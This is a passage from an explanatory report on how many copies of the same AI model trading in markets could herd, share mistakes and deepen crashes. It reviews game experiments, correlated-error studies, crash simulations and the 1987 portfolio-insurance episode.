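Here f is the strong players' share of the group. With the estimates above, the fraction is about 26% for two strong players, 56% for three and 86% for six. If everyone runs the strong model, it is 100%, so the model's judgement contributes nothing. The players did not know how many others ran the same model, so they could not have calculated the fraction.

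The strong players also made little use of the random numbers. The obvious rule was to choose one side for numbers below a half and the other side for the rest, but their choices matched it only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A broker that wants its copies to randomise would probably do better to build the random draw into its software than to suggest it in a prompt. The pilot did not test random numbers with all 11 players running the stronger model, which is the case closest to a market full of copies.

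### When variety makes overload worse

The physicist Neil Johnson, who helped develop the crowd-anticrowd theory of the minority game, has worked on two related studies. Both use versions of the El Farol bar problem, in which the number of places can differ from half the number of players.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had four agents compete for two places. More than two agents sought a place in 72.5% of rounds with larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% with smaller ones. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, this would have happened in 31% of rounds. Mori and Johnson warn that personality prompts and methods of adding randomness also varied between runs, so model size may not explain the whole difference. The result fits the finding by Ross and colleagues that more capable models act more alike, but does little to confirm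 it.

The personality prompts also had a large effect. With three agents and one place at the bar, the agents overloaded it in 89% of rounds when every prompt described an optimist, 81% when every prompt described a trend follower and 25% when every prompt described a cautious person. Agents prompted to do the opposite of most people overloaded the bar in 70% of rounds, because they all used the same approach to differ from the majority.

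In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) reports that mixing different models can make overload worse. Seven agents running very small, old models, such as GPT-2, competed for one to six places. When there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, varied models that learned from their results caused more overload than a baseline group labelled "identical". When places were plentiful, the varied group almost never caused overload.

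Johnson explains this by the size of the groups that form. In one version of the experiment, the seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent acting alone. The sum of the squared group sizes, as in the crowd and anticrowd formula, is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven moved together. But a group of three is still too large for two places, though it fits easily into five.

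However, Johnson calculated the "identical" baseline by assuming that every agent tosses its own coin, weighted so that the expected number of agents seeking a place equals the number of places. These agents could not herd. Identical models that also learned from their results did worst when places were scarce. The study therefore shows that well-chosen private randomness can beat variety, not that copies do. Choosing the weights also requires knowing how many places and agents there are, which a broker would rarely know about a market.

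### One model in different trading systems

In all these games, the copies had similar prompts and information. Trading agents often have different data, tools and roles, which can make copies of one model trade very differently.

Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, ran GPT-4o-mini on historical prices of Apple, Google and Nvidia shares from the first quarter of 2024. An analyst agent that saw only market data earned 33.1%, and its largest fall from a peak was 9.1%. Adding company accounts, news and social media posts lowered its returns and increased its losses. When a second, trader agent made the final decision from all the sources, the return was 13.6% and the largest fall was 5.0%.

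These results show that copies with different set-ups took different amounts of risk. The copies did not necessarily place opposite orders, since one agent can earn less than another by buying fewer shares of the same company. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues did not report correlations between the agents' orders, and the simulated trades had no effect on prices.

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *When Agents Trade*. They put five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into four trading systems, each with its own roles, memory and rules. All the agents received the same prices and news summaries every day in August and September 2025 and chose whether to buy, sell or hold. The table gives their returns on Tesla, whose shares rose 47% over the period.

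| Trading system | Return with GPT-4.1 | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| InvestorAgent | +41% | +11% to +41% |
| DeepFundAgent | −6% | −15% to +14% |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29% | −29% with every model |
| TradeAgent | −39% | −39% to +22% |

An agent can lose 39% on a share that rose by 47% only by betting against it much of the time. The copies of GPT-4.1 in InvestorAgent and TradeAgent must therefore often have held opposite positions, although they had identical parameters and received the same news.

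HedgeFundAgent earned identical returns with all five models when trading Tesla, a drug company's shares and two cryptocurrencies. This suggests that the system's own rules, rather than the choice of model, determined the trades. A broker that lets its customers choose among five models but runs them all in such a system may offer no real variety.

Qian and colleagues conclude that a system's design matters more than its model. Most of these results fit that conclusion, but swapping the model in TradeAgent changed the return on Tesla by about 60 percentage points. Two months of trading in four assets is also too little to show whether the conclusion holds in general.

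### From roads to markets

Researchers rely on games partly because they have so little data from real trading. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that none of the studies it reviewed had applied existing measures of herding to agents in live markets.

Road and bar games probably exaggerate the harm that copies acting alike would do in an ordinary market. A driver has to choose one road, whereas a trader can sell a tenth of a holding, look at the new price and decide whether to continue. When too many copies sell, the price falls, which gives others a reason to buy, and market makers earn money by buying. Like the minority game, these games treat an even split as the best result, but in a market it can be right for most traders to sell.

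Prices may not solve the problem, however. Copies in the road game kept choosing the slow road even when they saw both travel times. In a market, they would also have to work out whether a falling price meant that a share had become cheap or that other traders knew something they didn't. And they may all send their orders before any of them sees a new price, as in the share-buying example.

The games are most informative about situations where everyone needs the same scarce thing at once, such as a buyer in a thin market or cash from a fund that is hard to sell quickly. They also give brokers a reason to be careful with the messages they send to customers' agents. If a broker told every agent that others may be about to sell, it could change thousands of orders, and nobody could predict the effect by testing one copy.

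Markets also contain a game in which matching pays. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, simulated a market in which six agents forecast the price of an asset and earn more for accurate forecasts. Their forecasts also set the price:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3)/1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%, so fair value is 3/0.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, and if everyone forecasts 105, it is about 103. Forecasts are therefore nearly self-fulfilling, and an agent does best by forecasting close to what the others forecast.

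Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets of six copies. Markets of the same model almost always behaved the same way in every run. Four models formed a bubble every time, with the price rising above 300, and ten never did. Copies of Gemini 3 Flash forecast a price of exactly 60 throughout. In an earlier experiment with people, five of six groups formed bubbles. So copies can keep a market very steady or destabilise it every time, depending on the model, and a broker could find out which by testing the model beforehand.

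Markets that mixed different models were harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues combined six models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, and bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm period. The steadier models had adapted to the others. In a market with five copies of a bubble-forming model, Gemini 3 Flash stopped forecasting a price of 60 and followed the trend. It earned more than the five copies and made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini also adapted, but it dampened the bubbles.

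*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found similarly mixed results in simulated markets where language models traded. Combining DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o Mini kept prices much closer to fair value than GPT-4o Mini did alone, but some other combinations did as badly as the more bubble-prone of their models did alone. In both studies the agents could calculate fair value from a few numbers in their instructions, which makes it much easier to trade near that value than it would be with a real company's shares.

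## What happens when every copy makes the same mistake

People who follow the same trading rule still have to read the news themselves. If a thousand people follow the rule "sell when a company is in serious trouble", some will doubt a shocking headline, some will misunderstand it and some won't see it until the evening. A thousand copies of one AI model share the same interpretation of the headline as well as the same rule. They also all depend on the company that runs the model.

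### Four ways to fail together

Copies can all misread the same text. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets of 15 agents whose cash, shareholdings and investment goals differed, and in which a company announced that it was issuing new shares. When all the agents ran a small model from Mistral, every order after the announcement in all 30 runs was to buy. When they all ran a small Qwen model, every order was to sell. All the Qwen orders were mistakes if the share was too cheap after the news, and all the Mistral orders were mistakes if it was too expensive. Text can also mislead people who all follow the same rule, but they rarely all misread it in the same way.

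Copies also share blind spots, which are untested situations that the model handles badly. For example, *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that language models adopted unsupported analyst ratings about 30% of the time on average, with rates from 10% to 60% depending on the model. People who follow the same rule also share its gaps, but they can read the rule, notice a gap and ignore the rule when it gives an absurd answer. A copy that checks its own order, however, uses the same parameters that produced it.

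The third problem is that an update by the provider can change every copy overnight, whereas people in a crowd change their rules one at a time. In the Federal Reserve's test with swapped colours, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have reversed nearly every copy's trades, which in this case would have been an improvement. An update can also introduce a fault. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes how the US trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated old code on one server in 2012. Its system sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. That fault stayed within one firm, but a faulty update to a popular model could reach the customers of many brokers. Brokers could reduce the risk by moving customers to a new version in stages.

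The last problem is an outage, which can stop every copy from trading at once. People who share a rule would all stop together only if their broker or the exchange failed. Zhang's trading system received no calls from Claude on November 23 and 24, 2026, because the connection to the model failed, and it carried on with Gemini and DeepSeek. Customers who used only Claude would have had no substitute. If the copies usually buy underpriced shares, there will be fewer buyers if prices fall during the outage, but the market may be calmer without them if they usually sell when prices fall.

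### When a more accurate model leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) uses a model of hiring to show that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. The best would add $100,000 to profits, the second best $10,000 and the third nothing. A ranking of the candidates is either correct or puts the best one last. Each firm's managers get the ranking wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's managers. A commercial algorithm gets it wrong only 10% of the time, but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who is left.

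If both firms rely on their managers, they miss the best candidate only when both sets of managers are wrong, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both use the algorithm, they miss the best candidate 10% of the time. The table shows one firm's average gain.

| This firm's choice | Rival relies on managers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on managers | $53,000 | $49,500 |
| Use the algorithm | $58,500 | $50,000 |

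Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then makes $50,000 on average, when it could have made $53,000.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions, but the losses in their examples are small. In one, three firms score 0.551 on average with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4%. With some patterns of error, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

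Some of the assumptions hold reasonably well in trading. Each customer has a reason to choose the most accurate model whatever others choose, and chance largely determines whose order arrives first. Human errors are less alike than those of language models, though they are not fully independent.

The hiring model assumes that only one firm can have each candidate, which doesn't hold in markets. A thousand investors can own shares in the same company, so a late buyer can still get them but pays more. The hiring model also leaves out prices, which can make a shared mistake less or more harmful. If the copies overlook a good share, other traders can buy it. If the copies all sell a good share at once, their own orders lower the price they receive.

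### How often different models make the same mistake

Customers could protect themselves by using different models, if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

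Later studies found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly 98% of the time.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how the sentences in each pair relate. By the effective number formula, the models' votes were equivalent to those of 2.2 independent judges, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

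A trader, however, only chooses between buying and selling, so two models that are both wrong about a share are always on the same side. The important measure is therefore how often they are wrong at the same time. Forecasting tests come closer to measuring this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical groups of people. Three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

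Zhang measured an even higher correlation, 0.96, for calls on real stocks. That figure comes almost entirely from unanimous Buy calls, where the models had to be right or wrong together. Over the whole period, DeepSeek recommended selling in 27% of its calls and Claude in 2%. The models therefore differed more than the correlation suggests, but almost all of their differences occurred when at least one of them made no call.

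Even when different models do have less correlated errors, they may accept almost as many of the same falsehoods. If two models each accept a fraction p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p at 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this share from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving p to 10% while leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. So in this example, improving the models helps more than making them more varied.

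*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models and also found that variety had only a weak effect. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers used another method to read the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly.

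One model may also place most of the orders in a market that contains several, because some models trade more than others on a given piece of news. Li and Bandyopadhyay ran markets with equal numbers of agents from three model families. When they added explanations to an announcement of layoffs, the Mistral agents' share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%.

### One false headline and 400 agents

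Wang and Saxena measured how a shared mistake could affect prices. They first asked three models what to do with 300 shares in a large company. They gave each model 108 market situations, three times each. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, was investigating the company's accounts.

| Model | Sold after the headline | Without the headline |
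|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | Sold after large falls if it was already losing money |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Often bought after falls, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money |

When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. Selling some shares after such a report could be sensible, but the models mostly acted as if the report were certain to be true.

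The models did not share every mistake. Wang and Saxena also showed them a false Associated Press tweet from 2013 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon from 2023. DeepSeek and Gemini sold at least 90% of the time, while Luna nearly always held its shares and usually said the news needed confirmation. Gemini had sold only 28% of the time when the tweet had its original wording, often because it recognised the hoax. After the researchers replaced one name, it sold 96% of the time. A broker that tests a model on famous past cases could therefore miss how it reacts to false news it doesn't recognise.

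Hundreds of simulated agents then traded with the probabilities measured for one of the models. Their market had one stock with a constant fair value of $100, so the headline was always false. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, about as long as a popular open-source trading system took to make one. The agents did not all decide at the same moment, but any agent that sold did so in one order. Other traders knew the fair value and bought 80 shares per second for every dollar the price was below it.

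Under steady selling, the price stops falling when these traders buy as many shares as the others sell:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

A single investor who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 per second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, close to the 2.6% in the simulation. Four hundred agents together own the same number of shares, but the headline reached 14 out of 15 of them and they sold within about four minutes. That is about 467 shares per second, for which the formula gives a fall of $5.83. The average fall in the simulation was larger, about 9.6%, probably because some orders arrived close together and each order moved the price further once the market had become volatile.

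With 400 agents, the price fell by at least 5% in every run, whichever model they used. With DeepSeek, this happened in 2% of runs with 100 agents and 92% of runs with 200 agents. The price recovered within minutes, but the 400 agents' customers had lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with doing nothing.

US exchanges have a safeguard called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, the price could not move more than 5% from its average over the last five minutes, and trading paused if it stayed at that limit for 15 seconds. Trading never paused in 300 runs with the false headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price and the limit kept moving down.

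In a separate experiment with no headline, a large outside seller, modelled on the one in the US "flash crash" of May 2010, pushed the price down by 9.2% when no agents were present. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 17.3%, because the agents sold once it had dropped and they were losing money. Gemini agents increased the fall only to 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect. In this case, the harm came from how the model reacts to falling prices and did not require the agents to believe anything false.

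Two controls outside the model removed both effects. One froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The other stopped an agent from buying more than its original 300 shares, and from trading at all once it had lost 3%. With both in place, the headline lowered the price by only 1.1%, and the outside seller lowered it by 9.2%, the same as without agents. With 400 Gemini agents, the freeze started without good reason about 2.4 times in a calm hour. When Wang and Saxena made agents sell at a 3% loss instead of stopping them from trading, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

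### What people did in 2000

People have made the same kind of mistake without sharing a model. On August 25, 2000, a false press release said that the technology company Emulex was under SEC investigation, that its chief executive had resigned and that it would report a loss. According to the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000), a news service ran a headline about it at 10:13 am. Over the next 16 minutes, investors traded 2.3 million shares and the price fell from almost $104 to $43. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it the release was false. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) notes that several news organisations repeated the release. The shares closed that day at $105.75.

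This 59% fall was much larger than the one in the simulation, so a false report can be very damaging even when investors share no parameters. But every sale in 2000 had a buyer, and anyone who doubted the news could buy at less than half the usual price. When Wang and Saxena gave the three models a version of the Emulex release, the models sold everything in every decision. If such copies held most of the shares in a market, fewer investors would doubt the news, though nobody knows what proportion of Emulex's shareholders sold.

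### Would real agents sell everything at once?

The simulated crash may depend on agents selling their entire positions at once in a market with few buyers. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that their simulation resembles the market for a thinly traded stock, and they tested several changes to it.

- When each agent split its sale into four orders over four minutes, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did in every run.
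- When the number of traders buying below fair value doubled, 200 agents again caused no crashes and 400 always did.
- When each agent made decisions at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs and 600 in 97%.
- In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run.

The objection is therefore right about the number of agents, but the problem remains. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 agents would be only about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported in September 2026. However, all 1,500 would have to own the same stock and act on the same model's decisions. Each simulated customer also has $30,000 in a single company. If real customers held $3,000 each, it would take about ten times as many of them to cause a crash.

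The models did choose to sell everything, but they were prompted for a single order and were not told that thousands of other agents might be selling too. A broker could change the prompt in both respects. The simulation is too optimistic about buyers, who always know the fair value and never run out of money. In August 2007, many of the funds that normally bought falling shares had to sell.

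## Whether shared opinions or shared selling rules cause the crashes

Investors who disagree about every company will still sell together if the same fall in prices triggers the same automatic selling rule. Some researchers therefore think the rules attached to customers' accounts matter more for crashes than how many customers share a model.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The best-known example is portfolio insurance, which American pension funds adopted in the 1980s to limit their losses. A formula set how much of a fund's money could be in shares, and lowered the amount as prices fell. In a simple version,

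value of shares held = m × (wealth − floor)

The floor is the value the fund wants to protect, and m is a fixed multiple. Suppose a fund has $100 million, a floor of $80 million and an m of 3. It holds 3 × $20 million = $60 million of shares. If they fall by 10%, it has $54 million of shares and wealth of $94 million. Under the formula, the fund can now hold only 3 × $14 million = $42 million of shares, so it sells $12 million, or 20% of its original holding. It does this whatever its managers think the shares are worth.

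The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for the US president, found that a typical formula called for selling more than 20% after a 10% fall. Funds had $60 billion to $90 billion under such formulas, and the total had more than quadrupled during 1987. Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock exchange.

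The decline began on Wednesday, October 14, after a poor US trade figure and a proposal to end tax benefits for company takeovers. By Friday evening, prices had fallen about 10%. Under their formulas, the portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one fund's adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares. Other traders expected the insurers to keep selling and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. On Monday, October 19, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by 22.6%. Portfolio insurers accounted for over 40% of that day's trading in index futures, excluding trades by market makers.

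Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, argued in 1988 that these sales could hardly have lowered the market by 20%, because insurers had sold only one share in every 500 on October 19.

Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, concluded that even a fairly small amount of formula-driven selling can cause a crash, because investors use prices to judge what shares are worth. Suppose an investor values a share at $100 and its price drops to $90. An investor who knows that a formula caused the drop will see a $10 discount. One who suspects that the sellers have bad news might lower the valuation to $95, see a discount of only $5 and buy less. Brunnermeier and Pedersen attribute the market's fragility to this uncertainty about how much formula-driven trading there is. Krause, in *Hedging and market crashes*, describes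 the extreme case, in which total demand shrinks as the price falls and a small piece of news can cause a very large drop.

AI agents could cause the same confusion. If thousands of accounts sell because of a shared rule, other investors may think that the sales are based on private information.

### The feedback multiplier

A selling rule deepens a fall through the same kind of loop as margin calls on leveraged funds. If every 1% fall triggers sales that lower prices by another κ (kappa) percent, an initial fall of 1% grows to

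1 + κ + κ² + κ³ + … = 1/(1 − κ)

With κ = 0.5, the multiplier is 2. A 4% fall is followed by falls of 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on, bringing the total to 8%. With κ = 0.8, the multiplier is 5, and a 4% fall leads to a total fall of 20%. If κ is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and the selling stops only when the sellers run out of shares or something else changes.

Three things determine κ:

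κ = share of the market under the rule × percentage of holdings sold per 1% fall × price fall per 1% of the market sold

Suppose accounts with the rule hold 5% of the market and sell 2% of their holdings for each 1% fall, as the fund above does. Suppose also that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%. Then κ is 0.05 × 2 × 5 = 0.5. If the accounts hold 8% of the market, κ is 0.8, and at 10% it reaches 1. None of the three terms depends on whether the investors use the same model or agree about anything.

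Economists still disagree about how large κ was in 1987 because they disagree about how much a given amount of selling lowers prices. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) calculate that portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion over four days, or 0.63% of the market. By the conventional rule that selling 1% of shares lowers prices by 1%, these sales would have lowered prices by only 0.63%. Kyle and Obizhaeva's own method treats a day of trading in the whole market as equivalent to 225 days in a single share, because large orders arrive much faster in the whole market. It gives a fall of about 17%, compared with an actual fall of 32%.

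If that estimate is right, and the insurers sold only because prices were falling, κ was about 17/32, or 0.5, and the market would have fallen by about 15% without portfolio insurance. If the insurers had sold the $20 billion to $30 billion their formulas required, the same method gives a κ between 0.7 and 1. Their failure to sell that much may therefore have limited the damage.

The method is imprecise, however. It predicts a 46% fall for the crash of 1929, when prices fell 25%, and a 0.6% fall for the flash crash of 2010, when they fell 5%. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), also doubted that a selling loop caused the 1987 crash. It argued that such a loop explains at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, which resulted from a wider change in what investors thought shares were worth.

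### A simulation of AI-managed savings

Kohli published the most detailed test of whether AI agents could repeat 1987 in October 2026. The simulation has 20 shares, with returns resampled from 8,312 trading days between 1990 and 2022. Each customer has an agent, which does the following:

1. It forms an opinion of each share. Part of this opinion is common to all AI models, part is specific to one provider's model and part reflects the customer's circumstances.
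2. It tilts the portfolio towards the shares it prefers. Each customer normally keeps between 30% and 90% of their money in shares. The agent updates the tilt only when the customer chats with it, which happens more often after large price moves.
3. It checks risk every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which would halve a customer's shareholdings if their volatility rose to twice the target. Three in ten have a loss limit, which halves the holdings after a 15% loss.
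4. It trades at once. Orders move prices by the square-root law, and the effect fades over the following weeks.

To estimate how alike the opinions are, Kohli used data on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the world market. The chance that two customers use the same provider, written H, is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.66. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in opinions is personal to the customer, and takes from Ross and colleagues an estimate that 48% of the rest is common to all models. The correlation between two customers' opinions is then

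0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

The effective number of traders is 1/0.49, or about 2.0, even with millions of customers. It is 2.7 with the market shares of companies that sell AI models to businesses. It would be only 3.5 even if every customer had a different provider, because so much of the variation is common to all models.

Provider concentration did not make crashes worse in the simulation, even with so few independent opinions. The bad-week fall, Kohli's measure of the five-day losses caused by the agents' own trading, was no larger when all customers used one provider than when their opinions were nearly independent. It did roughly double when the agents' share of the market quadrupled.

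Kohli's explanation is that opinions mostly move money between shares. An agent that prefers one company to another buys the first and sells the second, which hardly affects the whole market. A market-wide fall requires many agents to cut their total holdings at once, and the selling rules make them do this. For comparison, Kohli gave the same opinions to a traditional automated adviser that reviewed each account once a month, on staggered dates. The bad-week fall was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the AI agents as with the traditional adviser.

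Kohli also added agents to real price histories. In early 2020, when the 20 shares fell by 39.7%, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008, they made the overall fall 1.5 points smaller, although their trading lowered prices by 6% at one stage. They sold early in that long decline and bought again as volatility eased, before prices reached their lowest point. Agents therefore did the most harm in fast crashes. The replay of 2020 may overstate their effect, because the real prices already reflect selling by funds with volatility targets.

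### When one provider's model fails

Provider concentration did matter when a model made a serious mistake. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic about shares for five days, as a false report or a corrupted data source might.

| Provider's share of agents | Largest fall caused |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.05% |
| 40% | 0.67% |
| 10% | 0.19% |

The damage grew with the provider's share, but slightly less than proportionally. When the same error reached every provider's agents, the fall was about 1.2% with one dominant provider and about 1.3% with ten equal ones. Having more providers therefore protects the market from one company's faulty update, but not from a false headline that causes the same error in every model.

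This experiment also limits Kohli's conclusion about opinions. In the ordinary runs, an agent's opinions only tilt a portfolio around its normal holdings, so they are unlikely to cause a market-wide sale. Once many agents become pessimistic about shares in general, their opinions can lower the whole market even without a selling rule.

### Which remedies worked

Kohli compared several remedies in a market where agents manage 5% of all shares.

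| Change | Effect on the bad-week fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| More personal opinions | 3% to 6% larger |
| Random noise in each agent's opinions | Up to 12% larger |
| Spreading trades over five days | 24% smaller |
| Varying the settings of selling rules | 52% smaller |
| Capping the agents' share of trading | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Slower trades, varied settings and a cap | 63% smaller |

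The strictest cap worked best by itself, but it limited trading on more than half of all days. In the combined remedy, a looser cap applied on only 0.7% of days because the other two measures had already spread out most of the selling. The combination had no measurable cost for customers. It reduced the extra fall in the 2020 replay from 8.6 points to 2.5, although this varied widely between runs.

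Giving each agent its own random noise made the agents trade constantly but left their selling rules just as alike. At the highest noise setting, portfolios turned over 11 times a year, and customers were worse off by the equivalent of 2.3% a year.

The best remedy also depends on the selling rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced the bad-week fall by 65%, and slower trading reduced it by 19%. All the agents were reacting to the same rise in volatility, so making them react at different levels helped most. When every agent had a loss limit, slower trading reduced the fall by 34%, while varying the settings made no clear difference. Customers with different portfolios already reached their loss limits at different times, but each then sold half of their shares at once.

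Kohli suggests that a variety of models would at least reduce crowding in individual shares. The evidence for this is weak, because having ten equal providers reduced price moves in individual shares by 5% at most, whereas more personal opinions reduced them by 10% to 15%.

### How the assumptions affect the result

The result on concentration depends partly on the square-root law. Suppose a share's price moves, in dollars, by the square root of its order imbalance. If selling rules trigger four sell orders for each of two shares that nobody else is trading, both prices fall by $2. Now suppose shared opinions have already led to 100 buy orders for one share and 100 sell orders for the other, moving their prices by +$10 and −$10. If selling rules then add four sell orders for each share, the moves become +$9.80 and −$10.20, so the average price falls by only 20 cents.

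Shared opinions can therefore soften the effect of the selling rules in this model, and in some of Kohli's runs the bad-week fall was smaller with one provider than with independent opinions. With straight-line price impact, the four orders would have the same effect in both cases, and when Kohli used that assumption, concentration had no clear effect. The finding that concentration does not worsen market-wide falls holds under both assumptions, but the finding that it might reduce them depends on price impact not being a straight line.

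The simulation is also weak evidence for a selling loop like the one that may have operated in 1987. Kohli built an index to predict the bad-week fall from market volatility, price impact and the size of swings in the agents' orders. In simulated markets set aside for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in the fall, while provider concentration explained none. Adding an estimate of κ to the index did not improve it. Even with linear price impact, a selling rule on every account and agents managing 20% of the market, the estimated κ was only 0.06, which gives a multiplier of 1.06. The agents mostly sold together because they reacted to the same outside shock, and their sales triggered few further sales.

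That could change if other investors withdrew when they were most needed, as many funds did in August 2007. Kohli's model represents these investors only by a formula for price impact. In one test that let price impact rise to three times its normal level during stress, one of the three simulated markets collapsed, but all three remained stable with the combined remedy.

Results also varied considerably between runs. In the baseline market, the average bad-week fall was 1.41% in one set of three runs and 1.95% in another set of four. The measured effects of the remedies are more reliable than this variation would imply, because Kohli tested each remedy on the same random events as the baseline. The combined remedy also reduced the fall by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions.

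A larger uncertainty is whether customers' accounts will have such rules. Kohli assumed how many do, and no data exist yet on how agents trade for the public at scale. Kohli's simulated agents also follow fixed formulas, whereas a real model may act as if it had a selling rule that nobody gave it. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, DeepSeek did this but Luna did not. When the rule comes from the model itself, using different models could make the selling less uniform, and Kohli's test of provider diversity could not detect this effect.

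### Hidden leverage in calm markets

Shared opinions and selling rules may also reinforce each other. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, April 2026) describes a model in which AI systems that interpret the market alike build up large positions while prices are calm.

A trading system can be divided into two parts. The first turns prices, trading volume and other data into a description of the market, and the second turns that description into a forecast. Two firms could use the same first part and each train their own second part. Their forecasts might differ on most days, but neither firm's system could react to anything missing from the shared description.

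Qiu and Han expect systems with similar descriptions to tend to trade in the same direction, which would make price trends smoother. A risk formula that measures recent volatility would then treat the market as safer and allow larger positions. When a shock raised volatility, all the systems would have to sell at about the same time.

Their formula for positions shows how large the effect could be. If a system's forecast does not change, its position eventually settles at

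forecast/(risk aversion × volatility²)

When volatility halves, the system's position grows to four times its size. If volatility then returns to its old level, the system has to sell three-quarters of what it holds. Trading costs make it adjust gradually, but it adjusts faster when volatility is high. For example, a system that closes 10% of the gap between its current and target positions each day in a calm market would close 50% a day if volatility tripled. Positions can therefore take weeks to build up and only days to unwind.

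Kohli's simulation could not produce this build-up, because its volatility target cuts a customer's holdings when markets are rough but never raises them above their normal level when markets are calm. The idea does have some historical support. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, pension funds that adopted portfolio insurance typically put more money into shares as prices rose in 1987, because they expected the formula to sell their shares in time.

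Qiu and Han have not reported any simulation results, so their account remains a hypothesis. They propose a useful test that compares two groups of systems. Forecasts differ by the same amount on average within each group, but only one group shares a description of the market. Both groups use the same kind of risk formula and go through a calm period followed by a series of shocks. If the group with the shared description suffers deeper falls, similar selling rules cannot be the whole explanation. If both groups fall equally far, Kohli's case for changing the selling rules first would be stronger.

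## What real markets show so far and what supervisors are doing

No public data show how much trading is done by copies of one model. Robinhood had reported 150,000 agent accounts by September 2026, equal to about 0.5% of its customer count, but that figure does not cover how much money the agents manage, how often they trade or which model each one runs. Researchers have instead studied how share trading changes during ChatGPT outages, and supervisors have mostly relied on surveys and simulations.

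### How many firms let agents act

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial markets, published a survey of financial firms in October 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the main results:

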